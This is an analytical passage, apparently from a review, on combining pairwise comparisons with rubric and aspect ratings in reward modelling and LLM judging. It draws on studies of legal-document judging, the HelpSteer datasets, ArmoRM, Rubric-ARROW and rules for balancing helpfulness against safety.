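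The win rate is calculated from individual judgments, with a tie between two rubric scores counting as half a win. Chance would give 0.5. For the rank correlation, the team combined all the judgments on a task, averaging the rubric scores and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons. A task gets 1 if the three levels are in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders would average zero.

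The lawyers' individual comparisons matched the intended order only about two-thirds of the time, but pooling them produced a rank correlation of 0.908. On average, each pair of levels received 17 comparisons per task. If 17 people judge independently and each is right 67% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Individual rubric scores were so close to chance that pooling them helped little. Yang and colleagues add that more raters would not help if a rubric's average scores don't follow the intended order.

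For preference data, the win rate is usually the more relevant number, because developers rarely collect 17 judgments on a pair. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, though they usually saw different versions of the documents. Two independent judges would agree about that often if each was right two-thirds of the time. The study can't show whether lawyers agree more about comparisons than about rubric scores, because different lawyers compared exactly the same pair only three times.

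The time saving also depends on the number of documents. Three documents require three rubric scores or three comparisons, but the number of pairs grows faster than the number of documents. At the median times above, comparing every pair would stop saving time at about six documents. Developers can avoid this by comparing only some of the pairs, as the geography study did.

### Models as judges

Yang and colleagues also gave the same work to eight language models. All eight did better with comparisons, most of them by a wider margin than the lawyers. These are the win rates for five of them:

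| Judge | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.820 | 0.533 |

GPT-5.4's rubric scores were worse than chance because of the deductions. On average, GPT-5.4 awarded 9.4 points to intermediate documents, 9.9 to good ones and 10.3 to excellent ones, which is the intended order. But it also deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points respectively, so the totals were about 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, with the excellent documents last. When the team ignored the deductions, excellent documents outscored intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%.

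This supports the argument about weights, because the points that GPT-5.4 awarded reflected the intended differences, but the rule for combining them with the deductions hid those differences. It also shows an advantage of rubrics, since the team could find the cause and try a different rule without collecting new judgments. Deductions explain much less of the lawyers' results, where removing them raised the same share only from 57% to 63%.

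### The better document was almost always longer

The main objection to these results is that the document intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. Excellent documents were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers can't have chosen purely by length, or they would have picked the intended better document 99.3% of the time. They also didn't choose the longer document more reliably when the difference in length was larger. Still, a general preference for longer documents could explain much of their success.

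Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the difference in length. They kept the excellent document and had Claude write a new version of the weaker one, with a target length of

$$T = 2w_E - w_B$$

where $w_E$ is the word count of the excellent document and $w_B$ that of the original weaker one. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 3,000. The excellent document thus went from being 1,000 words longer to being 1,000 words shorter. Twelve of the original lawyers returned and judged 300 of these new pairs, each matching a pair they had judged before.

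They had chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time with the original lengths, but chose it 43.7% of the time with the lengths reversed, so they now chose the weaker one more often than not.

To estimate how much of the original advantage was associated with length, the team used a simple model with a length component $L$ and a component $Q$ for everything else:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

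$L$ is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 percentage points, and the remaining advantage $Q$ is 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3 points by which the original win rate exceeded chance. This estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% confidence interval is about 43% to 94%.

The model holds only if being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and nothing else changes. The second condition is doubtful because Claude wrote a new document instead of lengthening the old one. If it used the extra words for useful analysis, some of the estimated effect of length is really an effect of quality. If it mostly padded the text and the lawyers disliked the padding, the estimate is too low. A longer legal document may also deserve to win because it covers more exceptions and risks, so the 66% does not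 directly measure length bias.

Even so, the result considerably weakens the case for comparisons. According to the model, lawyers would choose the excellent document 57.0% of the time if length favoured neither side, while the rubric win rate in the main experiment was 54.2%. The gap is not a proper estimate of the advantage comparisons would keep, because the figures come from different sets of judgments and length may also have affected the rubric scores. But it suggests that most of the advantage could disappear if the documents were equally long.

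The model judges may have favoured length too, but the reversal involved only lawyers. Yang and colleagues predicted GPT-5.4-mini's choices better than the lawyers' when they used only surface features, such as word count, reading ease and the number of headings. Claude Opus 4.8's win rate of 0.890 is therefore hard to interpret, particularly because another Claude model wrote the documents.

### What the rubrics could detect

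Comparisons may also have looked better because these particular rubrics suited the experiment poorly. The rubrics were written before the six qualities to vary were chosen. The team checked 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that 67 corresponded to one of the six qualities, but mostly to completeness. So a document could improve a great deal in nuance or clarity of reasoning without earning many more points.

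Individual criteria usually did not separate the documents. When the team compared an excellent document with an intermediate one on a single positive criterion, both received the same number of points 75.4% of the time. The excellent one received more in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%.

Some of these ties may have been correct. One task is to say which form a company should use for a contested proxy statement, and its rubric has only two criteria. If all three documents name the right form, a client might reasonably value them equally, even though Claude was instructed to write them at different levels of quality. The intended order is only a stand-in for real quality, and it may be least reliable on simple questions like this one.

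The experiment also changes both the number and the form of the judgments, since the lawyers either scored one document on several criteria or made one overall choice between two. Comparing two documents on each criterion should work well if people are better at telling documents apart than at scoring them, and giving each document one overall score should work well if the important qualities are hard to list. Yang and colleagues tested neither combination, and they acknowledge that their design can't fully separate the two explanations.

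Comparisons had a larger advantage over rubrics among lawyers with 4 to 7 years of experience (win rates of 74.3% and 55.5%) than among those with at least 20 years (55.7% and 50.6%). If comparisons worked by drawing on experts' ability to recognise qualities they can't list, the most experienced lawyers should have benefited most. The results fit better with the idea that comparisons are easier, but the evidence is weak because only seven lawyers were in the most experienced group. Senior lawyers may also have been less impressed by long documents.

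Another limitation is that all six qualities varied together in the main experiment. With real responses, raters often have to choose between, for example, a thorough answer and a clear one, and they can disagree about that choice. Yang and colleagues therefore generated documents that were strong in some qualities and weak in others, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. The win rates were 0.58 for comparisons and 0.45 for rubrics, a gap similar to the one in the main experiment's documents. The team did not repeat this test with lawyers or train any reward models, so it is still unclear how either kind of label would affect a trained policy.

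### Why NVIDIA collected overall preferences

NVIDIA released two datasets of aspect ratings before HelpSteer3-Preference, which contains only overall choices. This change is weaker support for overall comparisons than it might seem, because NVIDIA still asked for ratings. The guidelines that Wang and colleagues reproduce tell raters to score each response on the same five aspects before choosing between the two. NVIDIA had also already collected overall choices alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings, but held them back until it had the resources to test whether they were useful.

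Wang and colleagues said they used overall choices for those earlier labels so that they could compare Bradley-Terry and regression models fairly, with labels collected in the right form for each. In early experiments, they had turned the differences between ratings into preferences, and the resulting Bradley-Terry models were comparatively poor. They suspected that people approach the task differently when they score responses one at a time, and that the ratings therefore miss small differences.

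The stated aims of HelpSteer3-Preference were better quality and more variety. Earlier public datasets relied heavily on simple prompts, and most were only in English. Wang and colleagues added science questions, coding tasks in 14 programming languages and conversations in 13 natural languages. So that raters could judge this material, they required a relevant degree for science and software engineering experience for code. None of this is an argument against aspect ratings. There was probably a practical reason too, since the best reward model in the HelpSteer2 experiments had learned first from helpfulness scores and then from overall choices. For HelpSteer3-Preference, the team also trained some models to write a critique before scoring a response, and rewarded them for predicting both the raters' helpfulness scores and their choices.

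The guidelines for this dataset also restrict the overall choice more than the case for comparisons suggests. Raters should consider helpfulness first, then correctness, then coherence. Length and complexity should matter only if the responses are otherwise tied. The guidelines tie the strength of the preference to the gap between the two helpfulness scores. "Slightly better" fits a gap of at most one point, and "much better" requires at least two. NVIDIA thus still decided which qualities should count most, but through instructions to raters instead of a formula. In the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference labels, the overall choices had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness, which suggests that helpfulness scores already contain most of the information in the overall choice.

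Agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference looks very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.890, but filtering probably explains a good part of it. In HelpSteer2-Preference, similar filtering and the removal of near-ties raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878. The HelpSteer3-Preference figure therefore doesn't show that people easily agree on overall choices.

Wang and colleagues trained the same base model once on HelpSteer2-Preference and once on the English part of the newer HelpSteer3-Preference. Accuracy on JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can identify the correct one of two answers, was 68.6% with the old data and 73.7% with the new. Since both datasets consist of overall choices, this result supports collecting better and more varied data but does not show whether comparisons work better than ratings.

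The results for code show a drawback of combining everything into one choice. Raters considered whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on the coding data got just 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding pairs right, the same as one trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, which excluded coding prompts. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because JudgeBench counts only correctness, while their raters also rewarded readability. With separate scores for correctness and style, a developer could have trained on correctness alone.

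## The case for combining aspect scores with overall comparisons

Training on correctness alone might help on JudgeBench, but most people who use a coding assistant also want code they can read. A model developer with separate scores for correctness and readability still has to decide how much weight to give each. Some researchers use overall comparisons to set these weights, so they use both kinds of label.

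### A fixed weighted sum

The simplest way to combine aspect scores is to give each aspect a fixed weight and add up the results. Wang and colleagues did this with the predictions of their HelpSteer2 reward model:

$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

Complexity and verbosity get no weight. The team chose the weights that best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. The weights therefore already come from comparisons, and RewardBench can't serve as an independent test of the formula. The team used the goodness score as the reward in reinforcement learning and to pick the best and worst of ten responses for direct preference optimisation.

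Small changes to the weights can matter. Suppose response A is fluent but contains errors, while response B is more accurate but disjointed:

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Goodness | Goodness if coherence has a weight of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Response A** | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5.35 | 4.95 |
| **Response B** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5.25 | 5.05 |

With the published weights, A wins by 0.10. If the coherence weight drops from 0.45 to 0.35, B wins by the same margin. The ranking flips at 0.4, where two points of coherence are worth one point of correctness. Few developers could say with confidence whether their users value coherence more or less than that.

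The weights also give a poor idea of how much each aspect affects the total, because an aspect only makes a difference if its scores vary. In HelpSteer2, the standard deviation is 1.27 for correctness and 0.65 for coherence, since nearly all responses were coherent. Multiplying these by the weights gives 1.02 and 0.29. A typical difference in correctness therefore moves the total about three and a half times as much as one in coherence, although correctness has less than twice the weight.

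### Weights that depend on the prompt

A fixed weighted sum of aspect scores uses the same weights whether a prompt asks about a drug dose or for a bedtime story. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one at NVIDIA, tried to fix this with a reward model called ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt could easily elicit a dangerous response, and much less when a user needs help with mathematics.

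They built ArmoRM in four steps:

1. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model and froze it. Its internal representation of the text became the input for the new parts.
2. They trained a linear layer to predict 19 aspect ratings from that representation, using eight datasets of rated responses.
3. They adjusted the aspect scores to remove their correlation with verbosity.
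4. They trained a small network, called a gate, that reads only the prompt and outputs 19 weights. No weight is negative, and together they add up to 1.

The final reward is the weighted average of the adjusted scores $r'_i$:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y)$$

The gate learns its weights $g_i(x)$ from overall comparisons in ten datasets, while everything else stays frozen. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss with the reward difference multiplied by a learned factor, so small differences between weighted averages can produce confident predictions.

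Suppose responses are scored from 0 to 1 on only two aspects, correctness and coherence. Response A gets 0.9 for correctness and 0.5 for coherence, and response B gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the prompt asks for a drug dose, the gate might give correctness a weight of 0.9 and coherence 0.1, so A scores higher overall, 0.86 to 0.63. For a bedtime story, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, and in a pair with the same aspect scores, B would score higher, 0.84 to 0.58. If raters preferred A's story, training would increase the weight of correctness on similar prompts, because A scored higher on correctness.

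The gate's input doesn't include the response, so it applies the same weights to both responses to a prompt. A policy therefore can't raise its reward by writing something that shifts the weights.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it was built on. Most of the gain came from difficult chat prompts (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while accuracy on ordinary chat fell slightly. But ArmoRM was also trained on many additional labels, and Wang and colleagues give no result for a version with fixed weights, so the improvement may have come from the extra data and not from the gate.

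### Learning which questions to ask

ArmoRM adjusts the weights on a fixed list of aspects, while *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses overall comparisons to improve the questions themselves.

Their system consists of two language models, both based on Qwen3-8B. The rubric generator reads a prompt and writes a list of criteria. The judge then reads one response and decides whether it meets each criterion. The score is a weighted average,

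$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $a_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weights $w_k$ are set in advance.

The generator learns from pairs in which the preferred response is already known. It writes a rubric, the judge scores both responses with it, and the generator receives this reward:

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \mathbb{1}\big[q\,(s_1 - s_2) > 0\big] - \lambda\,\Omega(\text{rubric})$$

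Here $q$ is 1 if raters preferred response 1 and −1 if they preferred response 2. The first term is therefore 1 if the rubric reproduces the raters' choice and 0 otherwise. Ω penalizes long or repetitive rubrics, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If raters preferred response 1 and the rubric leads to scores of 0.7 for response 1 and 0.4 for response 2, the generator gets 1 minus the penalty. If the scores are reversed, it gets only the penalty.

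The judge and the generator take turns learning from the same pairs. During the judge's turn, the generator stays fixed and the judge scores each response several times. Each score earns a reward of 1 if it falls on the correct side of the other response's average score. Before this training, both models go through a short warm-up, in which the judge imitates verdicts from GPT-5-mini, so the system doesn't rely entirely on preference data.

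The generator doesn't set the weights, but leaving out a criterion gives it a weight of zero. In one example, a user asked about the difference between birding and bird watching. A competing system called RIFL generated criteria about conciseness, organisation and neutral tone. An inaccurate answer passed most of them and won, even though the judge had identified the factual error. Rubric-ARROW's rubric focused on whether the answer addressed the question accurately, and the better response won.

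The reinforcement learning stage raised average accuracy across ten reward model test sets from 69.3% to 73.1%. RIFL, the closest trained competitor of the same type, reached 71.7%, only 1.4 points lower. Jiang and colleagues also trained policies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the scores of different reward models. Training with Rubric-ARROW raised the IFEval score from 77.3 to 80.7, while training with ArmoRM lowered it to 76.0. On InFoBench, the two policies scored almost the same, at 83.6 and 83.5.

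Two responses often tie because they meet the same number of yes-or-no criteria. To break such ties, Rubric-ARROW replaces each verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". If the judge is 95% sure that one response meets a criterion and 55% sure about the other, they get 0.90 and 0.10 instead of a point each. On InFoBench, this ranked 98 of 140 tied pairs correctly, compared with 63 for random probabilities. On IFBench, another test of instruction-following, it ranked 68 of 115 correctly, compared with 67 for random probabilities, so the judge's confidence didn't help break ties there.

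Another way to avoid ties is to show the judge both responses along with the rubric and ask which is better. Jiang and colleagues tried this using GPT-4.1 mini to write the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. Average accuracy was 42.1% when the judge scored each response separately and 71.3% when it compared them. A result below 50% suggests that many pairs tied and counted as errors. With an untrained Qwen3-8B in both roles, the gap was much smaller (57.3% and 58.9%).

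### Bias in the comparisons

Fitting weights to overall comparisons can bring back the biases that aspect ratings were supposed to avoid. If raters tend to choose longer responses, the weights will shift towards whichever aspects long responses do well on. Rubric-ARROW has the same weakness. A criterion such as "covers the topic in depth" helps the generator earn its reward whenever the longer response won, whether or not depth was the reason. The penalty on long rubrics doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't depend on the length of the response.

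Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with ArmoRM. Most of its aspect scores correlated strongly with verbosity, and they expected any set of non-negative weights to "inherit the bias", so they corrected the scores before training the gate.

The length correction is also the best reply to the objection. In an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, a preference for length is hidden among billions of parameters. With separate scores, a developer can measure how each aspect's score relates to length, correct the scores, and then check how much weight the model gives each aspect for a particular prompt. If 60% of a response's score came from its length, the developer could see that and change it.

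Aspect scores can correct only for biases that somebody has measured. ArmoRM could correct for verbosity because it had verbosity ratings, but a developer who suspects that raters favour a confident tone would need ratings of that too. The weights also become harder to inspect as the weighting gets more flexible. HelpSteer2's formula has three numbers, while ArmoRM's gate has more than two million parameters and can learn narrow rules about particular kinds of prompt that nobody is likely to check.

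### Adding up scores or asking for one

A developer can also avoid choosing weights by giving a judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with taking a weighted average of separate verdicts on each criterion. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively, so a response gets credit for avoiding the mistake.

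Their sodium bicarbonate question can show how a sum goes wrong. Its rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3. Imagine two answers:

- The first does the calculation well but then recommends the full 780 milliequivalents at once. If the judge gives it credit for the formula, the arithmetic, the patient's data and the severity of the acidosis, it gets 2.7 points and a reward of 0.51.
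- The second recommends about 150 milliequivalents, explains why the first dose is only partial and warns about overcorrection. It leaves out the calculation and the patient's data, so it gets 2.6 points and a reward of 0.49.

The dangerous answer wins narrowly, but a judge that gives one overall score could recognise that the dose it recommends makes the rest of the answer almost irrelevant.

In the experiments, the single score gave the strongest results overall in medicine and science, although both methods improved on the starting model. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed sums offer more control but "can be brittle". They leave the choice to developers because a sum is easier to interpret.

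The importance labels may matter less than the criteria themselves. In a smaller test on HealthBench, a policy trained with complete rubrics scored 37.2%, one trained without the labels scored 38.8%, and one trained with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%.

### Judges that disagree about the same rubric

A judge that gives a single score has to weight the aspects itself, and different judges weight them differently. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with five different judges. All five received the same instructions and the same medical and science rubrics, which Gunjal and colleagues had released.

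On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 0.257. Training raised this to 0.296 with the worst judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and to 0.339 with the best, GPT-4o-mini, which was about twice the improvement. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the results ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, which could have favoured the policy it trained, but the rankings were similar when a model from another developer regraded them.

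Averaging the ratings of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini produced a score of 0.307, which was higher than Gemini's 0.296 alone but lower than DeepSeek-V3.1's 0.338. Liu and colleagues got better results by ignoring the responses on which the judges disagreed most. If the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, the response received the average reward of the other responses to that prompt, so it had no influence on training. This removed about 5% of responses and raised the score to 0.347. Another version used DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, also gave more weight to whichever judge was more certain of its rating, and reached 0.364.

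In science, the best cutoff removed about 24% of responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges disagree more about what makes a good science answer. But the 5% and 24% are not directly comparable, because they come from different pairs of judges and different ways of calculating the reward. The final science result, 41.2%, was not significantly better than the 40.6% from the best single judge.

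The score also seems sensitive to the choice of cutoff. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, it was 0.314 with no filtering, 0.273 when the team removed 2% of responses, and 0.330 when they removed 5%. Removing only 2% of responses is unlikely to lower the score that much, so some of this pattern is probably chance variation between training runs.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of filtering. Sometimes judges disagree because only one of them has noticed that a response is dangerous, and the filter discards that warning.

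### When helpfulness can't make up for harm

In a weighted sum, a high score on one aspect can make up for a low score on another. That is often reasonable for coherence and brevity, but much less so for safety, because instructions for making a weapon are more dangerous if they are clear and complete. Developers have therefore looked for other ways to combine helpfulness with safety.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The policy received the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out an unsafe response, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it received the helpfulness score. This prevented a high helpfulness score from offsetting a low safety score. But helpfulness did not affect the reward on tagged prompts, so a flat refusal could score as high as a safe and useful answer.

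*Safe RLHF* (2023) treats harm as a limit. Raters compare the same kind of responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The first set of comparisons trains a reward model $r$, and the second trains a cost model $c$, which gives higher numbers to more harmful responses. The policy then has to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

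To solve this, the method turns the limit into a penalty and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\,(c(x,y) - d)\big]$$

The weight λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Suppose $d$ is 0. When λ is 0.2, a response with a reward of 3 and a cost of 4 scores 2.2, while a response with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1 scores 1.2. When λ reaches 0.5, the scores are 1.0 and 1.5, so the safer response scores higher. This is still a weighted sum at any moment, but the developer chooses the acceptable level of harm and training finds the weight. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that this approach lowered costs and raised rewards for Alpaca-7B, a small open model.

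A model can meet a limit on average cost and still produce rare but serious failures. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of 0. Safe RLHF also offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) proposes a version that is guaranteed to meet the limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the tradeoff between reward and cost while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights.

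OpenAI used a simpler rule for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that on safety-related prompts the reward is the product of a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \times s$$

A response that seriously violates OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score of 0, and so a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A response with minor violations gets an intermediate safety score. Indirect help, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative, also counts toward the helpfulness score.

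This example uses invented scores to show how the rules differ. A user asks for exact specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge remotely, which could be for a fireworks display or an attack. For the switching rule, we assume the developer has tagged the prompt as risky.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum (0.7 and 0.3) | Switching rule | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full specifications** | 0.95 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
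| **General guidance and where to find licensed help** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Flat refusal** | 0.1 | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.1 |

The sum ranks the full specifications first. A larger safety weight would fix this, but if it is too large, the policy gets little reward for helping whenever helping slightly lowers the safety score. The switching rule doesn't separate the guidance from the refusal, and only the product ranks the guidance clearly first. The product still lets helpfulness make up for some loss of safety, so a borderline response with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety score of 0.6 would get a reward of 0.6 and rank above the guidance.

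Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one trained to refuse unsafe requests and the other trained with their new method. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They also found the new version more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. An automatic grader found slightly more unsafe answers from the new version when users made openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, although the team thinks the extra failures were probably mild.

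These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show that multiplying is better than a sum or a limit, because the comparison was with refusal training. The new method also changed the example answers used to train the model before reinforcement learning.

The reviewers also compared the responses as a whole, choosing the one that better balanced being helpful with avoiding harm, and they favoured the new method. OpenAI used this comparison to check its formula, not to set it, so a bias in the reviewers' choices could distort the evaluation but would not pass directly into the policy.

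Other developers don't always combine aspect scores with a formula. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes preferring responses that both comply with its policies and are more helpful. Anthropic did not explicitly optimise a combination of separate scores, so the preferences themselves had to balance helpfulness against harm.

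## Whether aspect ratings carry separate information

Combining aspect scores is useful only if the scores differ. If a response's correctness score always equalled its helpfulness score, shifting weight between them would never change a ranking, and raters could save time by giving only one.

### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves over

Two aspect scores can correlate because the qualities themselves do. A strong model, for example, tends to write answers that are both accurate and clear. Scores can also correlate because the definitions overlap. For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues define a helpful answer as useful and correct, so a false answer should lose points for both helpfulness and truthfulness.

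The cause can also be the halo effect, the tendency of a rater's overall impression to influence their ratings of individual aspects. Someone who enjoys reading a fluent answer may give it a high score for accuracy without checking the facts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence of the effect in human raters going back to Thorndike in 1920, and for this reason its main experiments have model judges assess one criterion at a time.

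Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two scores have in common. A correlation of 0.9 therefore leaves

$$1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$$

or 19% of the variance in one score unexplained by the other. Helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 have a standard deviation of 1.27 points. Predicting them from a score that correlates with them at 0.9 would leave a typical error of 1.27 × √0.19, or about 0.55 points on a scale from 0 to 4. That half a point is the most the second score can add, and some of it is random rating error. So the correlation between aspects has to be read alongside the agreement between raters.

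### Human raters

Wang and colleagues report how closely ratings of each aspect track ratings of helpfulness in both HelpSteer and HelpSteer2. The agreement figures below are the final weighted kappas for HelpSteer2, after the team dropped the roughly 10% of samples with the largest disagreements. HelpSteer had only one rater per response, so it has no comparable figures.

| Aspect | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Variance not shared with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 |
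|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | – | – | – | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 11% | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 97% | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 99.6% | 0.548 |

Verbosity has almost nothing in common with helpfulness, but an agreement of 0.548 raises the question of whether the scores are mostly noise. Averaging several raters helps. If the scores of two raters correlate at ρ, the average of $k$ raters correlates with the average of $k$ others at

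$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

If we treat kappa as ρ, which is roughly right, the average of three raters' verbosity scores has a reliability of about 0.78, compared with about 0.69 for coherence and complexity. These estimates are somewhat high because the team kept the three raters who agreed best. Even so, most of the variation in verbosity scores would recur with different raters, and we could not recover it from a helpfulness score. This makes verbosity the clearest case of separate information in the dataset.

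The averages for correctness and helpfulness, by contrast, correlate at 0.94. By the same formula, both averages have a reliability of about 0.92, so if raters made unrelated errors on the two aspects, the correlation could not be much above 0.92 even if the two qualities were identical. The higher correlation suggests that the errors are partly shared, so that a rater who scores a response too high for correctness also tends to score it too high for helpfulness.

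The halo effect would produce that pattern, but so would a simple oversight. A rater who misses a false date will score both correctness and helpfulness too high, even if an overall impression of the response has no influence on the scores. In either case, the correctness score is a poor independent check on the helpfulness score.

The correlation for correctness rose between the two datasets, while the one for coherence fell. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models now write coherently almost all the time, so factual accuracy determines how helpful a response is. Changes in the measurement probably contributed too. Averaging three raters' scores reduces noise, which tends to raise correlations. Coherence scores also now cluster near the top of the scale, so they have less room to vary with other scores. These correlations therefore depend on the responses and the rating procedure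 as well as on the aspects.

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues also predicted helpfulness from the other four aspects and found that each contributed statistically significantly. With about 37,000 responses, however, even a correlation of about 0.01 after accounting for the other aspects would be statistically significant. Each aspect therefore carried some information that the others didn't, but possibly very little.

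Raters for Open Assistant, an older dataset, scored creativity and humour. Creativity had a correlation of 0.34 with overall quality, and humour −0.10. Both aspects are clearly distinct from quality, but they are also little help in judging which response is better. The pattern is the same in HelpSteer2, where correctness, the aspect that matters most for helpfulness, is nearly identical to it, while verbosity, the most separate aspect, hardly affects it. The extra scores may thus add little for a developer who only wants to know which response is better, but they are quite useful for one who wants to control verbosity.

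### Model judges

Models that score several aspects of a response may confuse those aspects, as people do. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that models often conflate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

Honesty and truthfulness, two of the four aspects GPT-4 scored in UltraFeedback, seem to overlap, though the evidence is indirect. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) simulated users who chose between responses according to helpfulness, honesty or truthfulness alone. A reward model then inferred from a user's choices which aspect that user cared about. Given ten choices, it predicted each type of user's preferences about as well as a reward model trained on that aspect. It separated honesty from truthfulness less clearly, which the researchers attribute to the two having similar meanings. This evidence is weaker than a correlation would be, because the researchers controlled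 how many pairs had conflicting scores. It shows that a model can distinguish helpfulness from honesty when they conflict, but not how often they conflict in the full dataset.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how much aspect ratings overlap by having four model judges compare responses on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. In a single answer, each judge scored correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and gave an overall verdict. Although the judges were instructed not to mix the criteria, most pairs of aspects had rank correlations above 0.93, so one ranking explained more than 86% of the variance in the other.

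Feuer and colleagues then tried to predict each judge's overall verdict from its five aspect scores, allowing for curved relationships and for aspects that matter more in combination.

| Judge | Variance in overall verdicts that the aspects leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
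| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

The five scores largely repeated one another and still missed much of what went into the verdict. The unexplained part may reflect a quality missing from the list, but it may also reflect inconsistency in the judge. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly judge the same answers to 500 prompts from a newer version of the benchmark. With nothing changed and the sampling temperature at zero, the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) differed between runs on 21.2% of prompts. Yorke used a different judge, so this figure can't be subtracted from the table, but it shows that unexplained variance need not contain anything useful.

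The high correlations don't prove a halo effect either. If a benchmark mixes strong and weak models, the strong ones should score higher on correctness, completeness and style. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows a similar problem with a measure of internal consistency. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. Internal consistency was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the figure from 0.01 to 0.68.

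Feuer and colleagues report a related measure, Cronbach's alpha, of about 0.90 or more for correctness, completeness and style. Given Zhu's evidence, we can't conclude from such figures that the judges assessed those aspects accurately. Researchers would ideally find out how much of the overlap between aspects comes from the judge by comparing it with the overlap in error-free scores, but such scores are hard to obtain for aspects like style.

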